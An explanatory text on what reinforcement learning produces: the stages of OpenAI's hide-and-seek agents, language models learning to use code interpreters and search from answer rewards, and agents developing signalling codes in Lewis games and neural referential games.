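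The seekers had no use for ramps until the hiders had shelters, because simply chasing the hiders scored more. If the hiders are in the open, a seeker that gives chase might find one after 20 steps and keep it in view. The seeker loses 20 points and then earns 124, for a total of 104. If it drags a ramp around first and finds the hider only after 60 steps, it scores 24, so training makes ramp-dragging less probable. Once the hiders are in a sealed shelter, a seeker that only chases scores −144. One that happens to use a ramp to get over the wall with 60 steps left scores −24, which is 120 points better than usual, so training reinforces the actions that got it there.

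Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, had called this process an autocurriculum, in which solving one social task often creates another. They give the example of a person alone at a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. If an opponent places white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for centuries.

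OpenAI's designers chose the objects, locks and preparation time that let agents learn to build shelters and use ramps, but they didn't decide that shelters would come before ramps. Some of their choices had a large effect on training, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared with its team, which could mean that training needed far more games. Competition doesn't guarantee that the next strategy will be easy to find. The hiders probably learned to counter ramps quickly because they already knew how to drag and lock objects, whereas the seekers had to discover how to use ramps almost from nothing.

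Other rules also led to tool use. In one variant, where the hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food, they pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still immobile, then trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

### How distinct were the stages?

The reward curves don't reliably show what the agents had learned. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a flat curve could mean that both were improving or that neither was. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they had discovered how to stop box surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

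Baker and colleagues measured how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked. The hiders moved and locked many more boxes during the preparation time once they built shelters, and ramps moved more in the main part of the game once the seekers used them. Box surfing was harder to detect because it increased box movement only slightly. These statistics don't show why an object was moved. A box dragged towards a shelter counts the same as one dragged away, so the researchers still had to watch games to recognise a strategy.

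The graphs show three separate training runs as well as the average, which matters because the average of three sudden changes at different times would look like one gradual change. The scale of the graphs can also make a change look more sudden than it was. Ramp defence looks like an abrupt response when plotted over all 380 million games because ten million games is less than 3% of the total, but those ten million games contain 2.4 billion steps. The episode counts are only approximate. They add up to about 110 million games for ramp defence, but elsewhere the paper gives 132 million for its default model. The results are good evidence that the strategies came in a particular order, but weaker evidence that each arrived at a sharp threshold in training time.

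Batch size, the amount of experience used for each update, had something closer to a sharp threshold. The default batch contained 64,000 chunks of play, each ten steps long. Halving it hardly changed the number of games that agents needed to reach ramp defence, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. Larger batches average out more of the luck in individual games, which may be why they helped the agents learn from rare successes. During training, PPO's reward-predicting network received full information about the world. When the researchers limited it to what the agent could see, the agents did not get past ramp use with the same amount of computation.

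Variety in the worlds also helped, although it gave the agents more situations to master. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent and the seven boxes had fixed shapes, so some of the variety was unnecessary. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four of the six stages. Teams of one reached only two, and their hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields instead of building shelters.

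### Did the agents understand their tools?

Rewarding curiosity, like competition, can get agents to handle objects without a reward for using tools. One such reward gives an agent 0.1/√N points the Nth time it reaches a situation, which is 0.1 points on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth. Baker and colleagues found that this worked well when only the positions of the boxes counted as the situation, since agents then had to move boxes to reach a new one. When the situation included everything the agents could observe, they moved boxes much less, presumably because they could reach new situations in many trivial ways. A second curiosity method, designed for complex observations, did only slightly better.

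With curiosity, a person therefore had to specify which kinds of novelty were interesting, whereas in hide-and-seek certain objects mattered because of the opponent. But the comparison measured only movement, and an agent can push boxes around without using them for anything.

The researchers also gave trained agents five new tasks and let them continue learning. They compared these agents with some that had trained on curiosity and others that started from random weights.

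| Test | Task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover, crossing walls by ramp | Slightly better than both |
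| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random weights, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most surprising, because the agents had learned to build shelters over hundreds of millions of games and still learned this task more slowly than networks trained from scratch. When Baker and colleagues tested agents from each stage, those from the first, before any tool use, did about as well on the two construction tasks as later ones. Memory did seem to improve, since agents from the sixth stage scored 20% higher on lock and return than agents from the first.

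The agents may still have learned something general about objects. Before each test, the researchers reset the network's final layer, so the agents had to relearn how to turn its representations into actions. In hide-and-seek itself, the hiders' reward fell only gradually when the game contained more ramps or boxes than they had trained with. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned the skills, but that these were too entangled with the rest of the game to reuse easily.

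The five tests don't show whether the agents chose tools because of what the tools do. Like animals, the agents may have learned to use tools fluently through practice alone. A better test would give seekers an open shelter, or a ramp too low to get them over the wall, and check whether they left the ramp alone. Without such evidence, it is safer to say that the agents learned to use particular objects effectively in one game than that they understood what ramps are for.

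### What later experiments found

The early stages have been reproduced. *SRL* (2023) describes a large-scale training system. Its developers reran the experiment with the original settings and saw the first four stages, up to ramp locking. The replication wasn't fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on both projects. The other training systems the developers tried could not handle the huge batches required. When they doubled the size of the play area, the agents took almost twice as long to reach the fourth stage with the same computing resources.

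Chen, Xu and colleagues, including Wu, sped up the process in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), using a simpler version of the game with one room. Ordinary self-play starts every game from the beginning, so agents seldom reach the situations from which they could learn most. Chen and colleagues often started games from situations that agents had already visited, favouring those where estimates of future reward were changing quickly or were uncertain. While hiders were learning to build forts, for example, many games began with them already inside the room. All four stages appeared with half as much experience, so playing against an opponent evidently produces useful problems, but not in the most efficient way.

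A more independent replication attempt achieved less. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, used flying agents, which did not need ramps. They reported chasing and fort building, but they had rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows and designed a series of increasingly difficult levels. They also claimed that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million, but the original figure was 25 million games, or 6 billion steps, and the original agents had no reward for closing anything. Without the designed levels, the hiders only ran away, but that training run lasted 3.3 million steps, far too few to show that competition alone would have failed.

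Drone racing is a cleaner test of what an opponent adds. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two simulated drones against each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one behind its rival, and 50 for finishing a lap first, and it lost points for crashes and sharp turning commands. On a difficult track with obstacles, a drone trained alone with the same rewards completed none of its 50 three-lap runs. Drones trained against a rival could race on that track, and across all tracks they won an average of 91% of simulated races against drones trained by other methods.

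Agents trained in competition also learned to overtake and block, which no reward mentioned, and slowed down when the opponent had crashed. The skills transferred to real drones, but not to every opponent. In three real races against an erratic drone trained by another method, the competitively trained drone crashed each time, twice when it had a clear lead. The experiment involves no tools, but it supports the broader claim that agents can learn skills through competition that they don't learn when trained alone with the same reward.

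The narrow transfer in hide-and-seek might also reflect how little variety one game offers. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports training agents over a vast range of generated worlds and multiplayer games. Each generation of agents learned from the best agent of the previous one. The agents tried things out, recognised when they had succeeded, and cooperated more with competent partners, including on many tasks unlike those in training. But much of the variety came from the program that generated the tasks, so we can't tell from this result how much competition contributed.

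*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with agents that have already learned about the world through pretraining. One hider and one seeker take turns, see only images, and act by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they review what happened and write lessons for the next round. In the recorded run, hiders built shelters by the fourth round (about 20 games), and seekers used ramps to cross walls by the tenth (about 50 games). The developers caution against comparing these numbers directly with the millions of games in 2019, because their agents already had abstract knowledge of tools. The agents still had to learn how to apply that knowledge, such as how close to the wall a ramp must be before a jump will clear it.

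## How do language models learn to use tools from reward on the answer?

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents started from random weights, so they had to learn what a ramp could do from play alone. A language model starts with much more knowledge because it has read many programs in pretraining, though it could not run them. Since 2025, several research groups have given models working tools, such as Python for calculation and search engines for looking up facts, and rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. Using a tool therefore earns little or no reward unless it helps the model answer correctly.

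### The training loop

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, trained models to solve competition mathematics with the help of a Python interpreter, which runs the programs they write. Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 5. One attempt might go like this:

1. The model writes some reasoning, then a short program that counts these numbers.
2. It writes a marker that announces the program's output. The system pauses the model, runs the program and inserts the result, 114, into the text.
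3. The model continues from the text, which now includes 114, and gives its answer.
4. A checker compares the answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO compares their rewards as usual. If a program crashes, the system inserts the last line of the error message instead of a result. By default, Li and colleagues let the model run only one program per answer, because waiting for programs slows training. A training step took 118 seconds without the tool, 237 with one run allowed and 288 with two.

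The update leaves out the text that the tool inserted. In symbols, ignoring GRPO's restraints:

∇J = E[ A · Σₜ mₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here A is the advantage of the whole attempt, and mₜ is 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for one that the tool inserted. The interpreter is part of the environment, like the lock in the key game, so the policy gradient has no terms for the tokens it inserts. If a trainer included those tokens, a successful attempt would make the model more likely to write "114" itself after such a program, which would teach it to guess results. Li and colleagues report that leaving these tokens out made training much more stable. The model still reads them, so it can learn how to respond to a result or an error.

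Programs spread under this reward if attempts that use them succeed more often. Suppose the model writes a program with probability p, and its answers are right a share r₁ of the time with a program and r₀ without one. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the policy has one adjustable number for this choice, the average update to that number is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

If the model succeeds 60% of the time with programs and 30% without them, the update is 0.072 when it writes programs 40% of the time, but about 0.003 when it writes them 1% of the time. If its programs have so many bugs that they lower its success rate, training makes it write programs less often. The effect of reward therefore depends heavily on how often and how well a model uses a tool before training.

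### What the models already had

Li and colleagues started from base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They gave the models no demonstrations of tool use, but their prompt asked for a solution that combined reasoning with programs, and 40% of answers contained code when training began. The prompt did not mention the marker that makes the system run a program, so the models must have learned in pretraining to write a program and then introduce its output. Li and colleagues say several behaviours emerged without explicit instruction. That may be true of checking an answer with code, but the prompt explicitly asked for code.

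*ZeroTIR*, the method in *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), started from general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models with up to 32 billion parameters, again without demonstrations. The paper calls the resulting code use spontaneous, but the system relied on the models to open a marked block of Python, a format they knew from pretraining. The paper also doesn't print the prompt, so readers can't judge how strongly it suggested using code. Access to a tool was not enough to make a model use it. The instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model wrote no code when it had the tool, while the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math used code in 95% of its answers.

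In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance taught their model much more before reward training. They collected written solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model replace calculations done by hand with programs and their results. They kept the solutions that still reached the right answer and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate them. They then began reward training, with a prompt that explained how to call the interpreter. By that stage the model had already seen when to write a program, how to format it and how to use the result, so reward could refine these habits but didn't originate them.

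Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, put examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and their main tool was a web search engine, which they could use up to six times per attempt. At first the prompt contained three worked examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then two, then none, though even without examples it still explained how to search.

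This method avoids the large set of solutions that ReTool needed, but the model still learns the procedure from examples before it has to work without them. Ye and colleagues say that reward training without such help often performs poorly, because models that can't yet use a tool explore ineffectively. ToRL's success is consistent with this, because marked blocks of Python are common in human writing, while few web pages contain a search request between special tags. In the formula above, p may start near 40% for programs and near zero for searches.

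The reward also depended partly on format. A correct answer was worth 0.8 points and correct format up to 0.2, and the format score fell slightly if the model never searched.

### How tool use changes during training

In ToRL, the share of answers with code rose steadily from 40% to 80% over the first 100 training steps. More of the programs ran without errors, and programs in correct answers did so more often than those in wrong ones. In ReTool, the share of answers with code rose to about 98%, and the programs became nearly five times as long.

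During training, ReTool's answers shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Most of the drop came early, probably because short programs replaced long calculations, and length then rose a little as the programs grew more complex. The model also wrote its first program earlier in the answer, which Feng and colleagues interpret as learning when to use the tool. But the change was modest, and they measured position as a fraction of the answer's length, so a change in how much the model wrote after the program would also shift this measure.

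Models also began to repair their programs. In one of ReTool's examples, the model called a function it hadn't defined, got an error message, wrote "Oops" and produced a version that ran. Feng and colleagues call this an "aha moment", because they had prepared no examples specifically to teach code correction. But they had prepared their examples under instructions to keep any failed attempts in the original reasoning, so the model had probably seen writers notice a mistake and start again. The error message also identified the undefined function. Li and colleagues found similar repairs late in ToRL's training, without prepared examples, but they don't report how often the model could make such repairs at the start.

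ZeroTIR's models first used code less, then much more. The formula predicts this if their early programs did more harm than good. *Agent RL Scaling Law* also reports that in more than 90% of the correct answers that used code, the model ran only one program, even when it could run more. Its explanation is that early attempts to use several programs failed too often, so training favoured one good program. Many problems may also need only one calculation.

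Yet allowing models to run more programs during training improved results. Models trained with a limit of eight runs scored over ten percentage points higher on AIME problems than models trained with a limit of two, when both could use 16 runs in the test. When only one run was available, the models trained with eight could do slightly worse. Perhaps a few hard problems need several programs, and a model that seldom practises on them can't use the extra runs well. This would also explain why allowing many more runs helps even though models average only one or two programs per answer.

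These changes look gradual over the course of training. The number of ZeroTIR's correct answers that used code did rise sharply, but it rose alongside the average reward. ToRL's code use climbed steadily, but it started at 40%, so its curve can't show how a model begins to use a tool it has almost never used. In that case, the formula predicts very slow growth followed by much faster growth, even without a sudden change in the model's understanding. The ZeroTIR paper's title refers to a scaling law, but the paper describes trends and leaves the law's mathematical form to future work.

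Small changes in training conditions sometimes made a large difference. With a limit of two code runs, ZeroTIR's smallest model hardly used code and averaged 10.3% across seven tests, about the same as without the tool. With a limit of four, it used code often and averaged 16.3%. More surprisingly, Ye and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.4% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, when they reduced the number of examples from three to two to none. It scored 20.8% when they added a one-example stage between two and none.

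A more gradual reduction should, if anything, have made learning easier. Ye and colleagues think the extra stage taught the model to stop searching too soon, since it finished more than 80% of questions within two searches. That would be a threshold in the training conditions, but they compare only two schedules, so chance variation in one run could also explain the result.

### What reward added in ReTool

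The clearest evidence about the value of reward comes from ReTool, because Feng and colleagues tested the model at several stages of training. They gave it 32 attempts at each AIME problem and averaged the results. The conference version of the paper (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added the untrained model's score on the 2025 AIME.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
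|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Prepared examples with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text-only examples, then reward without the tool | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Prepared examples with code, then reward with the tool | 67.0% | 49.3% |

On AIME 2024, the model reached 67% after 400 steps of reward training with the tool, while the text-only model reached 40% after 1,080 steps. The model with the tool had first gained 14 points by imitating the prepared examples, and reward training then added another 26.

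Comparing the number of steps overstates the time saved. If the tool slowed ReTool's training by as much as it slowed ToRL's, 400 steps with the tool would take as long as roughly 800 to 1,000 without it. ReTool's faster system for running programs may have reduced this slowdown. The text-only model also took the test without an interpreter, so the gap between 67% and 40% reflects both the usefulness of having the tool during the test and the effect of training with it.

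The gains in the other experiments are harder to measure. ToRL's 7-billion-parameter model got 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points more than a model given the same kind of training without a tool, but the test has only 30 problems and the model made one attempt at each. The paper also gives the model's average across five tests as 62.1%, but the five scores average 56.1%. The correct average reduces the model's lead over the tool-using Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct from 14.7 points to 8.7.

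*Agent RL Scaling Law* reports a large gain from tool use on AIME 2024 but none on MATH-500, whose problems are generally easier. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with up to 20 tool runs scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 13.3% for one trained without any. On MATH-500, the model trained with the tool scored 80.2% and the one trained without it scored 80.6%.

Ye and colleagues report that their method scores about as well as ReTool on mathematics without ReTool's large set of prepared solutions. But their scores are for Qwen3-8B, while the ReTool scores are the published ones for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B is a newer model whose earlier training already included reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this comparison whether examples in the prompt are as good as examples used for imitation.

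### A model that writes its own exercises

All these methods need questions with known answers. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own, using two copies of an instruction-tuned model with at most 3 billion parameters. One copy, the generator, writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call. For example, it might write a request for a flight to Rome on 3 May, a description of a flight-search tool, and a call with that destination and date. The other copy, the solver, sees the request and the list and tries to produce the same call.

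The generator earns reward for tasks whose parts fit together, for example when the call uses a tool on the menu and details found in the request. It also earns the full reward for difficulty when the solver succeeds in between a quarter and three quarters of eight attempts. It gains nothing for difficulty from a task that the solver never gets right, unlike in hide-and-seek, where one team gained whatever the other lost. This suits GRPO, because a model trained with it learns nothing from questions that it always or never answers correctly. After each round, the generator writes 10,000 tasks, and the researchers' program filters these to 2,000 for the solver to practise on.

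After three rounds, the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five tests of tool calling had risen from 24.9% to 47.8%. The best of four versions trained on existing collections of examples scored 46.1%, but Acikgoz and colleagues had not yet fully analyzed the variation between runs, so this small lead may not mean much. They have stronger evidence that the generator learns something useful, because the solver's final score was about 6 points lower when they stopped training the generator and used it only to write tasks. The smaller models improved quickly and stopped gaining after about three rounds, while the 3-billion-parameter model improved more slowly and was still gaining after five.

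*Tool-R0* describes this as learning from zero data, which is true only of the new training tasks. The starting models had already learned to follow instructions, and the researchers specified the subject of each task and the number of tools. Acikgoz and colleagues themselves write that the method can elicit latent abilities. The solver's reward also differs from the others because it depends on the call and not on what the tool returns. The results show that a model can teach itself to write more accurate calls, but not that it has learned to use what the tools return.

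### Needless calls and other failures

A reward for correct answers does little to discourage useless tool calls. If a model solves a problem in its head and then runs a program that confirms the answer, the program gets as much credit as the reasoning. Li and colleagues found some improvement during training, as more of ToRL's code came before the final answer and less came afterwards as a check.

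In their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) credit ReTool with reducing unnecessary calls by teaching models when they need a tool. The ReTool paper doesn't measure this. It reports that by the end of training, nearly every answer to an AIME problem contained code. AIME problems are hard, so the code may usually have helped, but a model that wrote code for every problem, whether or not it needed to, would produce the same figure. An experimenter could tell the difference by including problems that are easy to solve without code.

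Rewards for the tool itself can make the problem worse. In Ye and colleagues' scheme, a correct, well-formatted answer earns 1 point with a search and 0.98 without one. GRPO magnifies this small difference because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy question are correct and four of them include a search. The average is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the attempts with a search get an advantage of +1 and those without get −1. On questions the model can already answer from memory, the penalty trains it to search as strongly as a difference between right and wrong would. The number of valid searches did rise after the examples were removed, while the reward stayed fairly steady. However, Ye and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning to use the tool independently.

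Tool-R0 instead penalizes extra calls. It multiplies the solver's accuracy score by 1/(1 + 0.25n), where n is the number of extra calls, so one extra call lowers the score by 20% and four halve it. Errors such as choosing the wrong tool, making the wrong number of calls or adding arguments fell by almost half, leaving wrong values and missing details as the main problem. But the penalty needs a reference list of the right calls, which the other methods don't have.

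Li and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 points when a program didn't run, but this didn't improve results. They suspect the penalty encouraged the model to write very simple programs, which rarely crash but are less likely to solve the problem.

These figures measure how often models call tools, but not how much they depend on the results. In one of ToRL's examples, a result did change the answer. The model worked out in words that someone held balls numbered 2, 10 and 13, although the numbers went up only to 12. Its program printed 3, 10 and 12, and the model corrected itself. The papers on ToRL, ReTool and ZeroTIR don't show how common this is, because they report no test that replaced real results with false ones.

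Almost all of these experiments used Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so they are limited evidence about models with different pretraining. Hu and colleagues expect that deployed systems will combine instructions in the prompt, imitation of examples and reward. It will be hard to tell how much of such a system's skill with tools came from reward unless its developers test it after each stage of training, as Feng and colleagues did.

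## Do agents rewarded for cooperating invent a language?

The models that learned to call tools had already learned to write English in pretraining. To test whether reward can produce communication from scratch, researchers start with agents that share no signals and reward them for succeeding together. The simplest such experiment uses only balls and urns, and mathematicians have proved its outcome.

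### How a signal gets a meaning

The philosopher David Lewis described the signalling game in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal, which has no meaning at the start. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both players earn a reward if the receiver picks the one act that suits the state.

In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) analysed the game with two states, two signals and two acts. Their players follow a rule close to Thorndike's law of effect. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with a ball marked A and a ball marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with a ball marked 1 and a ball marked 2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that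 signal and performs the act marked on it. Both players return their balls to the urns they came from, and if the act matches the state, each player adds another ball of the same kind.

At first the players succeed half the time. Suppose that in their first success the state is 2, the sender signals A and the receiver does act 2. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls marked 2 and one marked 1. The next time the state is 2, the chance of success is

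(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18

or about 61%. In state 1 the sender still picks a signal at random, but the signals no longer work equally well. A leads to act 1 only a third of the time, while B leads to it half the time. The players will therefore tend to add B balls to the urn for state 1, although they have never used B successfully. By linking A to state 2, one accident has started to link B to state 1. The overall success rate has barely moved, from 50% to 51%, because state 1 has become harder.

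Argiento and colleagues tracked this imbalance with the quantity

Q = x₁A · x₂B − x₁B · x₂A

where x₁A is the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and so on. Q is zero when the signals carry no information about the state. After the success above it is −1/25. They showed that once Q leaves zero, the average effect of further play is to push it further in the same direction. Bad luck can reverse an early lead, but they proved that with probability 1 the players' success rate approaches 100%, and that each of the two possible codes emerges half the time.

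This can take a while, because each new ball matters less as the urns fill up. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. The success rate was typically above 99.9%, but three runs were still below 80%.

### Codes that merge states

With more states, the same players often get stuck before reaching a good code. When Barrett gave them as many signals as states, they failed in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight, though even the failed runs did better than chance.

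In one three-state run, the sender used two signals for state 1 and a single signal for both state 2 and state 3. The receiver answered the shared signal with act 2 about 62% of the time and act 3 about 38% of the time, and the players succeeded in two rounds out of three. They could have used one of the state 1 signals to separate states 2 and 3, but neither player could make that change alone. If the sender sent it in state 3, the receiver would respond with act 1, and if the receiver answered it with act 3, the state would almost always be 1.

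Playing more rounds hardly helps. In the four-state game, 23.2% of runs had failed after 100,000 rounds, and 19 out of 100 runs still failed after 100 million. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that the expected reward rises on average throughout the game, but that the players may still settle on a code that merges states or wastes signals instead of the best code.

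Merged codes are even more common when some states are rare. Barrett tried a game in which one state came up 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, and none of 100 runs reached a perfect code. Players who merge the two rare states still earn 90% of the possible reward, so they gain little by separating them. When the players also removed a ball after each failure, the share of successful four-state runs rose from 78.1% to 99.2%, but the same penalty made results in the eight-state game much worse.

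The problem lies partly in the learning rule. In the urn game, a sender in state 3 looks only at the urn for state 3, so it ignores whether a signal already has another use. *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (Shearer, 2025) instead gives the sender an urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for states. The sender goes through the signals in a fixed order, draws a ball for each, and uses the first signal whose ball matches the current state. The urn for a signal already used for state 2 will seldom produce a ball for state 3, so the sender usually skips that signal. The receiver chooses acts in a similar way. Shearer proved that these players reach a perfect code with probability 1, however many states there are and however rare some of them are.

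### From urns to neural networks

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017) gave neural networks a version of this task called a referential game. The sender saw two photographs, knew which one was the target, and sent one symbol. The receiver saw the same photographs and had to pick the target. The networks were rewarded only for correct choices, and they learned to succeed almost every time. But their symbols didn't match human categories very well, because any visual difference between two photographs can identify one of them. The match improved when the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, so they couldn't rely on incidental details of one picture.

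In many later experiments, the receiver learned the correct answer after each game, which gave it more information than a reward would. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) instead trained both agents by policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. These agents did better than agents whose receiver saw the answers. Their messages had ten symbols, each from a vocabulary of 20. When the researchers blanked out some symbols at random, the sender learned to include redundant information without being directly rewarded for it, so the receiver could often choose correctly from the symbols that were left.

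Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, put agents in a simulated flat world with landmarks. An agent's private goal might be to get another agent to go to a certain landmark. The agents came to use separate symbols for which agent they were addressing, what it should do and where. But training favoured a small vocabulary, which encouraged them to reuse symbols. Learning was also much easier than it would have been from reward alone, because all the agents shared one network and the simulator let training calculate how changing a symbol would change the outcome.

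*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) reports a contrary finding. One agent saw an object with one of four shapes, four colours and four styles, 64 possible objects in all. The other had to report two of these properties and could ask about them. With a large vocabulary, the answering agent could give every object its own symbol, which made the questions unnecessary. The pair solved the task on familiar objects but did badly on new ones. The agents developed something more like language only when the researchers cut the answering agent's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between questions. It then had to reuse each symbol, for example for one colour when the question was about colour and for one shape when it was about shape. Because it couldn't remember its last answer, it also couldn't combine two answers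 into a single code.

### Do the parts of a message mean anything?

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. There are several measures of this. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) introduced one called positional disentanglement in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. It asks whether each position in a message tells the receiver about one property and nothing else. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, uses this form:

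PosDis = average over positions of (I₁ − I₂) / I₁

For each position, I₁ is the largest amount of information its symbol gives about any single property, and I₂ is the second largest. A position that reveals nothing scores zero.

Suppose two codes describe four objects as follows:

| Object | Code X | Code Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | ab |
| Blue circle | ba | bb |
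| Blue square | bb | ba |

In code X, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Each position provides 1 bit of information about its own property and none about the other, so the code scores 1. In code Y, the first symbol still gives the colour, but an "a" in second place can mean a red circle or a blue square, so by itself it gives no information about colour or shape. The second position therefore scores 0 and the whole code scores 0.5, although both codes identify every object perfectly.

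Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlation between how compositional the agents' code was and how well they handled new combinations. Once agents had trained on enough different objects, they could generally describe new ones, even with a code that wasn't very compositional. For example, a sender could describe a size of 4 and a brightness of 1 by sending their sum, 5, and their difference, 3. Each symbol mixes the two properties, so the code scores badly on compositionality, but a receiver that has learned to undo the arithmetic can understand any new pair. New agents did, however, learn compositional codes more easily.

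A receiver may also fail to learn the structure in a message. If an urn-game receiver keeps a separate urn for each whole message, its experience with "red circle" does not affect how it responds to "red square". *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that learners in the standard models coordinate in this way, without learning what the parts of a message mean.

Some tasks encourage agents to name an object's features separately. In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2025) first gave a sender several targets that shared one feature, such as a blue circle and a blue square, so that the useful message was "blue". They then trained it to describe objects by combining the words it had learned. Agents trained in these two stages reached perfect accuracy and compositionality on several datasets. The training also included an objective that pulled the sender's internal representations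 towards a fixed stock of words, so the agents weren't trained only to succeed at the game.

### Passing a code to new learners

If compositional codes are easier to learn, agents may be more likely to develop them when new learners keep joining. In iterated learning, each generation learns the code from the previous generation's output.

Suppose there are five colours and five shapes, and a learner sees descriptions of only 15 of the 25 combinations. If every combination has its own unrelated word, the learner cannot work out the words for the other ten combinations and must make them up. If the code has one word for each colour and one for each shape, 15 well-spread examples can teach all ten words, and the learner can then describe all 25 combinations. The next generation gets its examples from this learner. Learners lose an arbitrary word whenever it is missing from their examples, but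 they can work out a missing word that fits a pattern. Patterns therefore spread over generations through a kind of selection that acts on the code instead of the agents.

A language has to be under pressure to be understood as well as to be easy to learn, because the easiest code to learn uses one word for everything. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008), people learned invented words for pictures of moving coloured shapes, and each person's test answers became the next person's lesson. The vocabularies shrank until single words covered many pictures. When the experimenters removed ambiguous words from each lesson, the words developed reusable parts.

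With neural networks, researchers can create new generations by resetting the receivers. Kaszyński trained each sender with three receivers and replaced all three with untrained ones after every 40 passes through the data. With two agents, 54% of runs produced codes he counted as compositional, compared with 20% of runs without resets. Using several receivers at once may also have contributed to the difference.

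### Foragers who can't understand themselves

Most of these experiments assign one agent to talk and another to listen. In *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), both agents could send and receive messages while moving around a 5-by-5 grid. The grid contained two items with different scores, and the agents had to pick up the higher-scoring one at the same moment. Each agent could see only the squares next to it and the score of one item. At every step, each could send one of four symbols. Both earned 1 point for success, plus a bonus for speed, and lost 1 point for failure. Each agent had its own network and learned separately by PPO, from reward alone.

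Two agents trained together succeeded 98.7% of the time, but an agent paired with an exact copy of itself succeeded only 6.5% of the time. Each agent had learned to speak one code and understand another, which was enough to communicate with a single partner.

Adding a third agent nearly eliminated the problem. Agents trained in groups of three succeeded 97.7% of the time with each other and 94.4% with their own copies. A likely reason is that each agent's task is easier when the other two speak alike, which leads all three to a common code that every agent both speaks and understands. A pair lacks this pressure because each agent listens to only one other speaker. Letting agents in a pair also practise with themselves had the same effect, raising success with a copy to 96.8%.

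Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each one only with itself and its two neighbours. Agents further apart used less similar codes and cooperated less well, rather like people whose dialects come from distant places.

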